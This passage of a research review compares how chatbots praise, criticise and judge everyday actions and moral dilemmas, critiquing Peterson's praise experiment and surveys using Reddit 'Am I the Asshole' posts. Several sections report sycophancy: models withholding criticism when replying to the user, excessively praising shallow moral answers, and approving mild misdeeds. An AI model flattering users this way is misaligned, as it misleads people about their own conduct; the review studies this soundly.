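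The other two experiments were about politics, and engagement rates varied much more in these. In one, users said they would support or oppose a news outlet, and in the other, one of 398 political leaders and heads of international organisations. For most models, an outlet's reputation for reliable reporting predicted praise better than its political leaning. Peterson found no sign that models favoured leaders from their developers' countries.

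The leaders experiment also shows that a high engagement rate can reveal little about a model's verdicts. GPT-3.5 praised or criticised in 91% of its replies, yet its average praise score across leaders was 0.06, and no leader scored beyond 0.4 in either direction on a scale from -1 to 1. It must have responded in much the same way to many users who supported a leader and users who opposed the same one. This is less surprising given the prompts, in which users planned to become "a propagandist" or to give an uncle the silent treatment, since a chatbot can object to such plans without taking a position on the leader.

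### Does matching people require so much comment?

Claude 3 Sonnet usually stayed neutral about politics but commented on everyday actions as often as the other models did. Peterson explains this with a "reticence-alignment dilemma". He says Anthropic trained Claude both to keep out of political argument and to give honest feedback when a user's plan is harmful. These aims conflict, in his view, because a model that avoids judging people cannot show that it shares their values, and no clear line separates political choices from personal ones.

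A small example shows how much a chatbot must comment to match people. It uses five actions whose human ratings rise in equal steps, plus a reversed version of each, for ten prompts in total. The table gives the praise scores of five imaginary chatbots, with the actions ordered from worst to best.

| Chatbot's habit | Praise scores | Prompts that get a comment | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
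| Comments more, the clearer the case | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Comments only on the best and worst actions and their reverses | −2, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 40% | 0.89 |
| Criticises the two clearest wrongs and never praises | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 20% | 0.89 |
| Takes a strong side on everything but the middle action | −2, −2, 0, 2, 2 | 80% | 0.95 |
| Praises everything | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | undefined |

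The second chatbot does not comment on six in ten prompts, yet it matches people better than any of Peterson's models did. The third gives no praise. It criticises users who plan either the worst action or the reverse of the best one, and gets the same correlation while commenting half as much. The fourth comments more than the first and matches people less well, because it treats mild cases like extreme ones.

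The dilemma is therefore mild. A chatbot that never comments has no praise scores to compare, and one meant to reproduce every gradation of human opinion must comment on the moderate cases too, but a chatbot can stay quiet about most plans and still agree with people about the clear ones. Peterson's list made comment look more necessary than it would be in ordinary use, because it consists largely of clear cases. The human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for ratings spread evenly over the same range, so they must be bunched towards the two ends.

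The six models show no sign of a trade-off between commenting less on everyday actions and agreeing with people. The rank correlation between how much a model commented and how well it matched people is −0.03. Llama 3 commented most and matched people least, while Qwen commented least and matched them third best. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

Llama 3 commented more often than any of the other five models, but its praise scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.83 against 1.07 to 1.18 for the others. Many of its comments must have cancelled out, probably because it often responded in the same way to an action and to its reverse. Such comments raise the engagement rate without improving the match with people.

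Some of the commentary may have been a response to the sentences around the actions. One prompt read "I'm overwhelmed and I'm just gonna be a feminist." Claude answered that it had no strong opinion on feminism, then proposed exercise, smaller tasks or counselling. Peterson takes this as a hint that the user should reconsider feminism. The reply could equally be a response to the word "overwhelmed", in which case an overwhelmed user who had decided against feminism would have received the same suggestions. The praise score uses subtraction, which cancels out a response that both users get, but the engagement rate counts that response twice.

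The trade-off also assumes that people would praise any action they judge to be right. The title of Anderson et al. (2024), *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, states the objection. Nearly everyone in the survey approved of smiling at a friend, but few people would congratulate a friend who announced a plan to do so. Schramowski and colleagues asked what one should do, not which actions deserve comment. A chatbot that answered "I'm going to smile at my friend" neutrally might be responding exactly as the raters would, but the praise score would count this as weaker agreement.

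Newer models, too, sometimes criticize a person's actions when asked about them but leave the criticism out when replying to that person. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", then sent the same post as a user's own message, with no question attached. Of the posts where a model had criticized the narrator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the criticism out of its reply to the user in 28%, GPT-5 in 41% and Llama 3.3 70B in 46%. Models rarely criticized the user when they had not criticized the narrator.

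Li and colleagues changed two things at once: the model was now addressing the person whose actions were described, and it was no longer asked to comment. Either change could explain why it gave no moral judgment. This hardly matters for Peterson's question, because his prompts also came from the user and contained no request. A neutral reply to such a prompt is poor evidence that the model would have no verdict if asked.

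### Do the models agree with one another?

Peterson describes "a remarkable degree of similarity" across the six models, but for everyday actions he reports only how well each model matches the human ratings. Two models can each resemble those ratings in different ways without resembling each other much.

The possible range is easy to calculate. If two models have Pearson correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same ratings, their correlation with each other must lie between

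r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

For Llama 3 (0.61) and Gemini (0.70), these limits are −0.15 and 0.99, so the published figures are compatible with praise scores that are unrelated or nearly identical. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral match people better, and their lower limit is 0.45, so their scores must agree to some extent.

The product r₁r₂ is a useful reference point within the range because it is the correlation two models would have if they departed from human opinion in unrelated ways. For Llama 3 and Gemini, it is 0.42. A higher correlation would mean that they share departures from human opinion. This kind of uniformity is more interesting because the good sense the models share with people cannot explain it.

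*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such shared departures. The researchers took 30 moral scenarios from published studies and changed a few words in each to greatly alter its meaning. People and models then rated how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4. For the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more.

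On the reworded scenarios, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, while the correlations between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B stayed between 0.71 and 0.91. The highest was between the two OpenAI models, whose correlations with people (0.46 and 0.53) would alone predict a correlation with each other of only about 0.24. Both rated the reworded scenarios largely as they had rated the originals.

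Models that are now old gave these ratings on request, so we can't infer from them what Peterson's six models did in conversation. The ratings do show that agreement with people is a poor predictor of agreement between models. Peterson has published his code and data, so anyone could correlate the six models' praise scores directly. A better analysis would also compare the raw codes, because two models can have identical praise scores when one praises good plans and the other only criticises bad ones, a difference users would notice at once.

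### The coding of the replies

The correlations also depend on how GPT-3.5 coded the replies. Peterson gave it sample phrases for each code. The samples for praise, such as "It's commendable that you...", are unmistakable. But one of the samples for criticism is "However, it's important to consider...", which chatbots attach to all sorts of advice. Another begins "Ultimately, the decision is yours to make..." and then criticizes the decision by suggesting that the user might reevaluate it. The opening words are a stock expression of respect for the user's choice, and if GPT-3.5 associated them with criticism, it would code many polite replies as critical.

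A low threshold for counting a remark as criticism inflates the engagement rate. It affects the praise score less, because a stock caution given in response to both an action and its reverse cancels out. The argument about reticence therefore relies on the less trustworthy of the two measures, the engagement rate.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) instead excludes neutral replies from its main measure, which is the share of approval among replies that explicitly affirm the user's action or explicitly decline to. This avoids the hardest coding decisions, but it can't produce an engagement rate. It also leaves out replies that seem neutral but, as the paper points out, work as tacit approval.

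GPT-3.5 was both the judge and one of the six models judged, and it came first by rank correlation. It may have been better at classifying its own phrasing, but any such advantage was probably small, since Mixtral did slightly better on the Pearson correlation. The risk that the judge made all six models look alike is more serious. GPT-3.5 was given only the reply, but a reply usually mentions the plan ("I can't encourage harming animals"), and GPT-3.5's own judgments of such plans are firm and quite similar to people's. If these judgments affected how it coded unclear replies, all six models would seem to share them. Peterson checked a few replies by hand, mostly ones with formatting problems. He reports no comparison with human coders on ordinary replies, though the published replies would allow one.

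### Actions the models may have seen before

The action list has been public since at least September 2021, and Peterson warns that the models may have been trained on it. If so, they could have learned the human ratings from it, and matching those ratings would be weak evidence of how they treat an unfamiliar plan.

Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 scenarios to change their meaning and compared how ratings by people and language models changed. People thought it good to campaign for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and bad to do so for rightfully convicted ones (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two 3.86 and 3.81. People condemned setting traps to kill stray cats and mildly approved of traps for rats, while GPT-4o-mini condemned both, though the rat traps less severely. On average, the rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini,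 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.2 for Llama 3.1. Some of the reworded scenarios are bizarre, such as one in which a man stops his wife from "leaving earth", and a model might reasonably assume the wording was a mistake. But Schröder and colleagues had told both people and models that the strange wording was intentional.

Peterson's design offers some protection here. His reversals are also small changes of wording that reverse the meaning, and a model that didn't respond to them would give the same reply twice and get a praise score of zero. Since the scores track human ratings fairly well, the models must have responded to most of the reversals. But this is an easy test, because "be a bad person" is as familiar a phrase as "be a good person". New actions, written after the models' training and rated by new people, would be a harder test.

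### What the match with people owes to human feedback

Peterson studied only finished chatbots, so he could not test his presumption that the praise comes mainly from training on human feedback. Some evidence comes from the study that supplied his list of actions. Schramowski and colleagues had collected the ratings to test BERT, an early language model that learned from books and English Wikipedia by filling in missing words and was never trained on choices between replies.

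They used BERT's embeddings because the model doesn't converse. They put 54 verbs, such as "steal", "lie" and "help", into questions like "Should I lie?", turned the questions into vectors, and found the direction along which the vectors varied most. Good and bad actions lay towards opposite ends. They used the position of any other action along this direction as its moral score. These scores correlated with the online ratings at 0.79, the same as Claude 3 Sonnet's Pearson correlation and well above Llama 3's.

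The comparison is loose, because the sets of actions differ slightly and a position among vectors is not the same as a reply. The choice of verbs also mattered, since random sets gave moderate correlations or none. Even so, a model can evidently learn from text alone which everyday actions people approve of. Training on human feedback may explain why chatbots open with "That's great!", but it isn't needed to explain why they say it about helping old people and not about lying to a boyfriend.

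### Related experiments on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Peterson's experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but several 2026 studies address parts of the same question. Newer models still differ in how readily they judge. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), none of the four models refused requests to judge everyday situations. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion in 65% of its replies, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often offered perspectives and suggestions without saying who was right. Peterson might have counted some of those suggestions as implied criticism, so the study's stricter definition may partly explain why its models differed more than his, whose engagement rates fell within a narrow range.

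In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied praise for what users say rather than what they plan to do. They gave chatbots a description of a user, such as a therapist or an engineer, and an answer the user had supposedly given to a problem. They then measured how far the chatbot's praise exceeded what the answer deserved, coming from such a person. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 42% of replies, GPT-5.4 in 54% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 68%. Claude called one shallow answer about why being a physician is moral "thoughtful and well-reasoned". On economics and chemistry questions, it praised excessively in about 1% of replies or fewer.

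Deciding how much praise is too much is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the research team about which replies went too far, with an average kappa of 0.45. A different standard would change the absolute percentages. The order of the models is more reliable, since the same standard applied to all of them. The gap between moral and factual questions is also more reliable, since it is too large to come from a small change in the standard.

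The study nearest to Peterson's in design covers only bad behaviour. For *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 192 messages, covering 64 situations in mild, medium and serious versions. In each message, a user describes doing something manipulative, self-important or callous and ends with a question that invites approval. The team sent the messages to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B. A model judge classed 90% of the replies as corrective, 5% as ambivalent and 4% as approving, and the rest were refusals.

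The models were most alike on serious wrongs and differed more on mild ones. Qwen3-Next corrected the user in every serious case but approved in 23% of the mild cases. Claude never approved, and GPT-5 hardly ever did. Peterson's list has many clear cases, so it would not have shown most of this difference.

The 90% figure also covers replies that users would hardly consider alike. One user said he tells his parents about his brother's financial risks and his sister's impulsive spending, and asked whether it is natural that his parents trust him more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out "red flags" in his account. GPT-5 began with "yes", called his honesty natural, and then explained how to report on his siblings fairly. Henestrosa and colleagues present both replies as corrective. On Peterson's scale, GPT-5's reply might well have counted as encouragement.

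Even among the corrective replies, the tone varied widely. Henestrosa and colleagues used a program to estimate the emotions in these replies. Caring outweighed disapproval by more than eight to one in Llama's replies, while disapproval outweighed caring by more than two to one in Claude's. These ratios are rough, because the program was trained on English social media comments and may be inaccurate for chatbot replies. But a user who confessed the same misdeed to both models would probably have felt comforted by Llama and told off by Claude, even though both said the behaviour was wrong.

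## Surveys of verdicts on moral dilemmas

In Peterson's experiment, a chatbot could praise a plan, criticise it or stay neutral. In a survey of verdicts, researchers describe a dilemma and make the model pick from a short list of answers, such as "permissible" or "not permissible". These answers are easy to count and compare, but the engagement rate loses its meaning because a model that would normally stay neutral has to take a side. In the survey that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, some commercial models refused a few of the questions. They answered when the team told them not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. Two models can therefore give identical answers in a survey even if only one of them would volunteer the opinion.

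### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

Scherrer and colleagues used 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with two possible actions. In one clear scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. They presented each scenario to 28 models in six forms (three phrasings, each with the actions in both orders), sampled several answers to each form, and averaged the results to estimate the probability that a model chooses each action.

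On the clear scenarios, most models chose the action that human annotators preferred, though at least seven of the 28 strongly preferred to cheat at cards by dealing from the bottom of the deck. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but some of the larger commercial ones usually favoured one action, by about 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favour the same actions. Their probabilities correlated at 0.75 or more for every pair, compared with at most 0.28 between any of the four and a group of mostly open models. For example, all four favoured continuing a revolution against an oppressive regime and refused to help the mother die.

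Scherrer and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences had produced this consensus. That explanation fits the open models in the other group, which were trained only on collections of academic tasks. But the two groups also differed in size and training text, and Google had not disclosed whether PaLM 2 was trained on human preferences. The comparison also left out every model that answered inconsistently or indecisively.

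Part of the consensus may simply reflect a habit of following moral rules. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, each of which sets a moral rule, such as "do not kill", against some reason to break it. In the median scenario, 19 of the 22 models chose to break the rule less than half the time. Most developers' newer models followed the rules more firmly than their older ones. Models that nearly always follow the rule will agree on most of these dilemmas, however they weigh the details.

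When Sauter and Schirmer rewrote scenarios to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with someone close, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. On average, the models responded most to the stated benefits, whereas 132 people who answered 20 of the scenarios responded most to the close relationship.

### Two surveys with opposite results

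Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum and asked for one of the forum's five verdicts on each. In one post, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety. Two models blamed the narrator, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both.

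Across all the posts, alpha between pairs of models ranged from −0.64 to 0.33. When the same model judged the posts again, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.89. Sachdeva and van Nuenen concluded that differences in training lead to fundamentally different approaches to moral reasoning.

Three of the seven models are poor evidence for this. Llama 2 7B blamed only the narrator in 79% of posts and only the other party in 1%. Mistral 7B blamed either nobody or everybody in three quarters of posts, and Gemma 7B was among the least self-consistent. These models are small, and their lopsided use of the labels probably reflects trouble with the task more than a moral outlook. The four commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2) are a fairer test, but agreement among them was still only 0.13 to 0.33.

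In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) reports much higher agreement. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B whether an action was permissible in each of 100 scenarios. Each model answered three times with extended reasoning (text that some models write before they answer) and three times without it. Alpha for the models' majority verdicts was 0.781 without extended reasoning and 0.789 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Kappa between Claude and GPT-5.5 was about 0.84 in both conditions.

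Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer and Qwen used 2,639, so the two conditions barely differed for Claude. The 100 scenarios cover only 70 distinct situations, because Madur included ten in two wordings and ten others in three versions that vary someone's background.

### Consensus and disputed scenarios

Without extended reasoning, the five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. Madur then compared agreement on these two sets with and without reasoning.

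| | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 79 consensus scenarios | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Alpha, 21 disputed scenarios | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Agreeing pairs of models out of ten, disputed scenarios | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Alpha, all scenarios | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The 1.00 is true by definition, as Madur points out. The 0.08, which he describes as near chance, is also largely a result of how the scenarios were selected. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree if one model dissents and four agree if the models split three to two. Since at most six pairs can agree on a disputed scenario, alpha for the set could not have been higher than about 0.2. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter and six split three to two, so the models were much closer to consensus than "near chance" suggests.

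Madur sees the rise from 5.4 to 6.7 as a sign that reasoning narrows disagreement, though he notes that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran. Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. Some scenarios were probably classed as disputed because a model's answers varied from one run to the next, and asking again, with or without reasoning, would restore agreement on a few of them. For the same reason, some of the consensus scenarios should gain a dissenting answer, and four did. Overall agreement hardly changed. A fairer test would sort the scenarios using one set of answers and measure the effect of reasoning on new answers from both conditions.

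Many of the disputed scenarios are standard puzzles of moral philosophy. Only Gemini approved of pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. The models also split over animal research, flag desecration and consensual cannibalism. Madur gives the individual votes for 13 of the 21 disputed scenarios. Four of those votes were three to two. In all four, Claude voted with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek with Qwen, so Gemini's vote decided the majority. Four cases are too few to show that the models vote in blocs.

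In his discussion, Madur names gene editing and autonomous weapons among the disputed topics, but his list of disputed scenarios includes only one of the ten contemporary dilemmas, the one about the race between AI safety and capability. The models were unanimous on the other nine, although people argue about many of them.

### Why the two surveys differ

Much of the gap in alpha comes from the correction for chance. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed only the other party in 87% and 88% of the forum posts. Two models with verdicts this lopsided would match on about 77% of posts by chance, and an alpha of 0.33 corresponds to matching on about 85%. In Madur's survey, two models matched on about 90% of scenarios on average, which is only slightly more. But those models gave both answers often, so they would have matched on only 56% by chance, and alpha was 0.78.

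Repeating the calculation for the other pairs of commercial models allows a comparison with *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the later study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. That study used the same forum and five labels with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

| Survey | Labels | Same verdict, average pair | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, four commercial models | 5 | about 71% | alpha 0.13 to 0.33 |
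| van Nuenen and Sachdeva, four later models | 5 | 71% | kappa 0.32 to 0.62 |
| Madur, five models | 2 | about 90% | alpha 0.78 |

On the forum posts, the later models gave matching verdicts no more often than the earlier ones, so someone switching between commercial chatbots was about as likely to get a different verdict in either study. The later models' agreement corrected for chance was higher because they relied less on the usual verdict that the other party is at fault. The two studies' posts and prompts were not identical, and Madur's models are newer still, but this comparison gives little reason to attribute his 90% to the models being newer.

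That leaves the number of labels and the difficulty of the cases. With five labels, two models can both clear the narrator and still disagree, if one blames nobody and the second blames only the other party. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited posts, 42% of the resulting changes in a model's verdict did not affect whether it found the narrator at fault. If disagreements between models divide in the same way, merging the labels into two, at fault and not at fault, would raise agreement from 71% to about 83%.

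Offering only two labels does not guarantee agreement, however. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose between two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas and agreed only about two thirds of the time, with a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36. Madur's scenarios are probably easier for models in particular, because they are short, like those on which Machidon found high agreement. Many are also famous cases, and Madur warns that the models may have memorised the standard answers.

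The existing data are enough to isolate the effect of chance correction and give some idea of the effect of newer models. They can't separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the difficulty of the cases, because the surveys with five labels used long forum posts and Madur used short scenarios. Recalculating agreement on the forum posts with the five labels merged into two would show how much the number of labels matters. The rest of the gap would come mainly from the cases and the models.

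### Cases that divide people

High agreement between models is less surprising when people agree too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, included some cases on which people were split. They asked ten models from nine developers which of two people was morally better, given only two past acts by each. The acts ranged from heroic self-sacrifice to serious crimes. The team used each model's choices to rate 160 such people, as chess federations rate players from wins and losses.

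The ratings correlated at 0.94 between models on average. Much of this agreement is to be expected, since any sensible judge ranks heroes above criminals, but the models also agreed on finer points. The team predicted each person's rating from the same model's separate ratings of that person's two acts, and the prediction errors still correlated at 0.57 between models. All ten models gave extra credit for heroism. On average, they rated people with one heroic act and one minor wrong above people with two small kindnesses, even when the separate ratings of the acts added up to the same total.

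Twenty-five people judged five pairs of this kind. They sided with the models in 62% of their choices, and two people agreed with each other only slightly more than half the time. In each pair, all ten models' ratings favoured the same person. This contrast may exaggerate how uniform the models are relative to people, because a rating pools many choices, whereas each person judged each pair once. If every model preferred the hero in only 60% of direct comparisons, the ten ratings could still be unanimous. A fair comparison would require asking each model to judge each pair many times and counting the individual choices.

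Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose ratings correlated at only 0.77 with those of the other ten models. It is both older and smaller than the others, so the result could equally mean that newer models are becoming more alike or that small models differ from large ones.

### Edited posts and changed instructions

A model's verdict can also change when the dilemma stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their forum posts in eleven ways, with instructions to leave the events alone:

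- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two changes of viewpoint removed the forum's jargon, one keeping the first person and the other retelling the story in the third.
- Six persuasive edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

They then compared each new verdict with the model's most common verdict on the original post.

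| Model | Surface edits | Changes of viewpoint | Persuasive edits | Original post, three runs not all alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Average | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise because 7.5% of verdicts changed after such edits, while a model's three unedited runs disagreed on 8.3% of posts. This comparison overstates the noise, because chance changes a single verdict less often (roughly 3% to 6% of the time) than it changes at least one of three. Even trivial edits therefore seem to change a few verdicts in a hundred beyond what chance would.

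Across all posts, self-justification by the narrator raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that others thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's wish to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended with his question, but three blamed him when it ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

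Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate text in which developers normally tell a chatbot how to behave, also changed 23%, with a range from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. These figures are not directly comparable with those for edited posts, because they come from only 100 posts, chosen so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. The most stable verdict, that only the other party is at fault, made up a quarter of this sample but more than half of the verdicts on the full set, so the sample makes the models look less stable than they would be on ordinary posts.

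The largest change came when the models received only the post, with no instructions. Verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict. The model judge that labelled these replies tends to miss tactful criticism, but even if every reply without a verdict had blamed the narrator, the share blaming the narrator alone would have been only about 30%. Of the verdicts that reversed on whether the narrator was at fault, 775 switched to clearing the narrator and 100 switched to blaming the narrator. A survey that requires a verdict thus overstates how often these models would tell users they were wrong.

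### How much disagreement is instability

Repeated runs of the same prompt differ too rarely to explain most of the disagreement between models, but sensitivity to wording could explain more. If two models had the same settled view of every post but the narration changed their verdicts in different ways, they would disagree about as often as one model disagrees with itself when the viewpoint changes, which was 24% of the time. The four models in the Fragility study disagreed on 29% of posts, so on this extreme assumption sensitivity to wording would account for most of their disagreement.

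The true share is probably smaller, because changes of viewpoint tended to push verdicts in one direction, towards blaming everyone or no one. When models' verdicts flip in the same direction, the flips don't add to the disagreement between models. Agreement between models rose by about one percentage point after these edits. A researcher could separate instability from lasting differences by taking each model's majority verdict over many versions of a post and then comparing the models. Averaging over question forms, as Scherrer and colleagues did, serves the same purpose.

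Models also tend to disagree with each other on the same posts where their own verdicts are unstable. In a further test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted how often three models rechecked their conclusions in their displayed reasoning. The models agreed on 82% of posts where they did little checking, but on only 25% where they did a lot. A survey with many borderline cases will therefore show more disagreement between models and less stable verdicts from each one.

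The answer format alone can create disagreement. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million requests, varying whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", which option came first and what the options were called. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to everything, and it often said "no" both to approving and to opposing the same act. Its bias towards the word "no" was still −0.70 with "yes" and "no" in either order.

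GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word, but it leaned towards approving whatever the question proposed, even when it could answer only A or B. A single yes/no question could therefore make these two models look opposed on a close case even if they share a view of it. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had no strong leaning and nearly disappeared where it had one.

Huang also asked the models to state a decision in their own words, and a second model recorded which course they chose. They committed to one in 97.5% of replies, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free answers probably lacked verdicts more because the models weren't asked for a judgement than because the format was free. Each model's decisions closely matched its numerical ratings of the same actions, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar orders by how far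 they favoured breaking a moral rule for the greater good. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, and its order differed from the others' across many wordings and rating scales. It was also the only model in Madur's survey to approve of the push from the footbridge, so at least some of its disagreement with the other models is a stable difference in verdicts.

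## Comparisons of the reasons models give

Two models can both call an action wrong but give different reasons. Researchers ask models to write or select reasons for their verdicts, then count how often each kind appears. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so these studies compare the justifications users read, not how models reach decisions.

### Reasons behind matching verdicts

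In Machidon's study, people and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) gave verdicts and chose reasons from fixed lists. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they could select any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. They classified the excuses that characters in the scenarios gave for not doing a duty, for example as irrelevant or morally wrong. For claims about fair treatment, they chose a ground such as "deserved" or "not deserved".

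| Reasons compared | Among people | Among the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday actions (Jaccard overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses (Jaccard overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Type of excuse (same choice) | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Ground for fair treatment (same choice) | 73% | 76% | 65% |

The last column also covers four smaller open models. The leading models agreed with one another on verdicts only about three percentage points more often than people did. The gap was much larger on principles for everyday actions, where overlap was 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. Overlap between a model and a person was 0.35, only slightly lower than between two people. The models' reasons therefore stand out more for their similarity to one another than for their difference from human reasons.

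This similarity may partly reflect the number of principles ticked. If one person ticks one principle and another ticks three, their answers overlap little, even if both think that harm matters most. Models that usually tick about the same number of principles would lose less overlap this way. Reliance on the two most common principles does not explain the similarity, because harm and respect together made up about 60% of the selections in both groups.

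The models differed most clearly from people in how they classed excuses. People most often classed an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (38% of their choices), while the leading models most often classed it as morally wrong (57%). In one scenario, someone explains that he isn't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Two of the three annotators marked the excuse as irrelevant, and every model marked it as morally wrong. Both answers are defensible, since stealing a car is wrong. A more ordinary scenario is better evidence of the difference. When someone says he needn't walk the dog because he walked it yesterday, all the annotators marked the excuse as irrelevant, but several models marked it as morally wrong. A chatbot that took the same view in conversation would sound preachy, although choosing a category from a list is not the same as writing a reproach.

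In the scenarios with excuses, people also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (27%), and models cited it much less. This difference could have been missed with a different list of reasons. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts models' reasons into 16 categories, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable, which suit decisions about whom to save but don't cover promises.

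Among the leading models, Claude and Gemini both matched the majority verdict about 89% of the time, but Gemini's mix of reasons differed considerably more from people's than Claude's did.

Such differences are easier to see when models write their reasons freely. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave eight models the Heinz dilemma, in which Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing an overpriced drug. All eight approved of the theft when pressed to decide. GPT-5 put life above property, Perplexity's model stressed Heinz's compassionate motive, and Grok 4 pointed to the failure of institutions. If Heinz were instead stealing the drug for a stranger who had offered him money, GPT-5's reason would still support the theft, but Perplexity's would not. However, Neuman and colleagues condensed each rationale to a few words, so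 a model that put one consideration first may also have mentioned the others.

### How many values models draw on

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with a much larger group of people. They used 1,618 dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole" forum and 51,776 comments that judged the narrator's behaviour and gave a reason. They rewrote the posts to disguise their origin, then asked ten models for a verdict and a reason, posing each dilemma once for every human comment it had. For each dilemma, they compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a model with that from the commenters.

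The models matched people closely when nearly all commenters agreed, and less closely as commenters became more divided. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models' shares differed from people's by about 34 percentage points.

Much of this pattern would appear even if a model always identified the majority view. A model that approves every time differs from commenters by 5 points when 95% of them approve, and by 45 points when 55% do. The dilemmas are spread evenly over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%, so a model that always sided with the majority would be off by about 25 points on average. OpenAI's models were off by 23 to 25. The result is therefore weak evidence that they misjudge what most people think, and better evidence that a model tends to repeat one verdict where people are divided. As a result, many users with similar problems may all get the same verdict.

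Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values expressed in each rationale and grouped them into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values appeared in both top tens, but the models cited them far more often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

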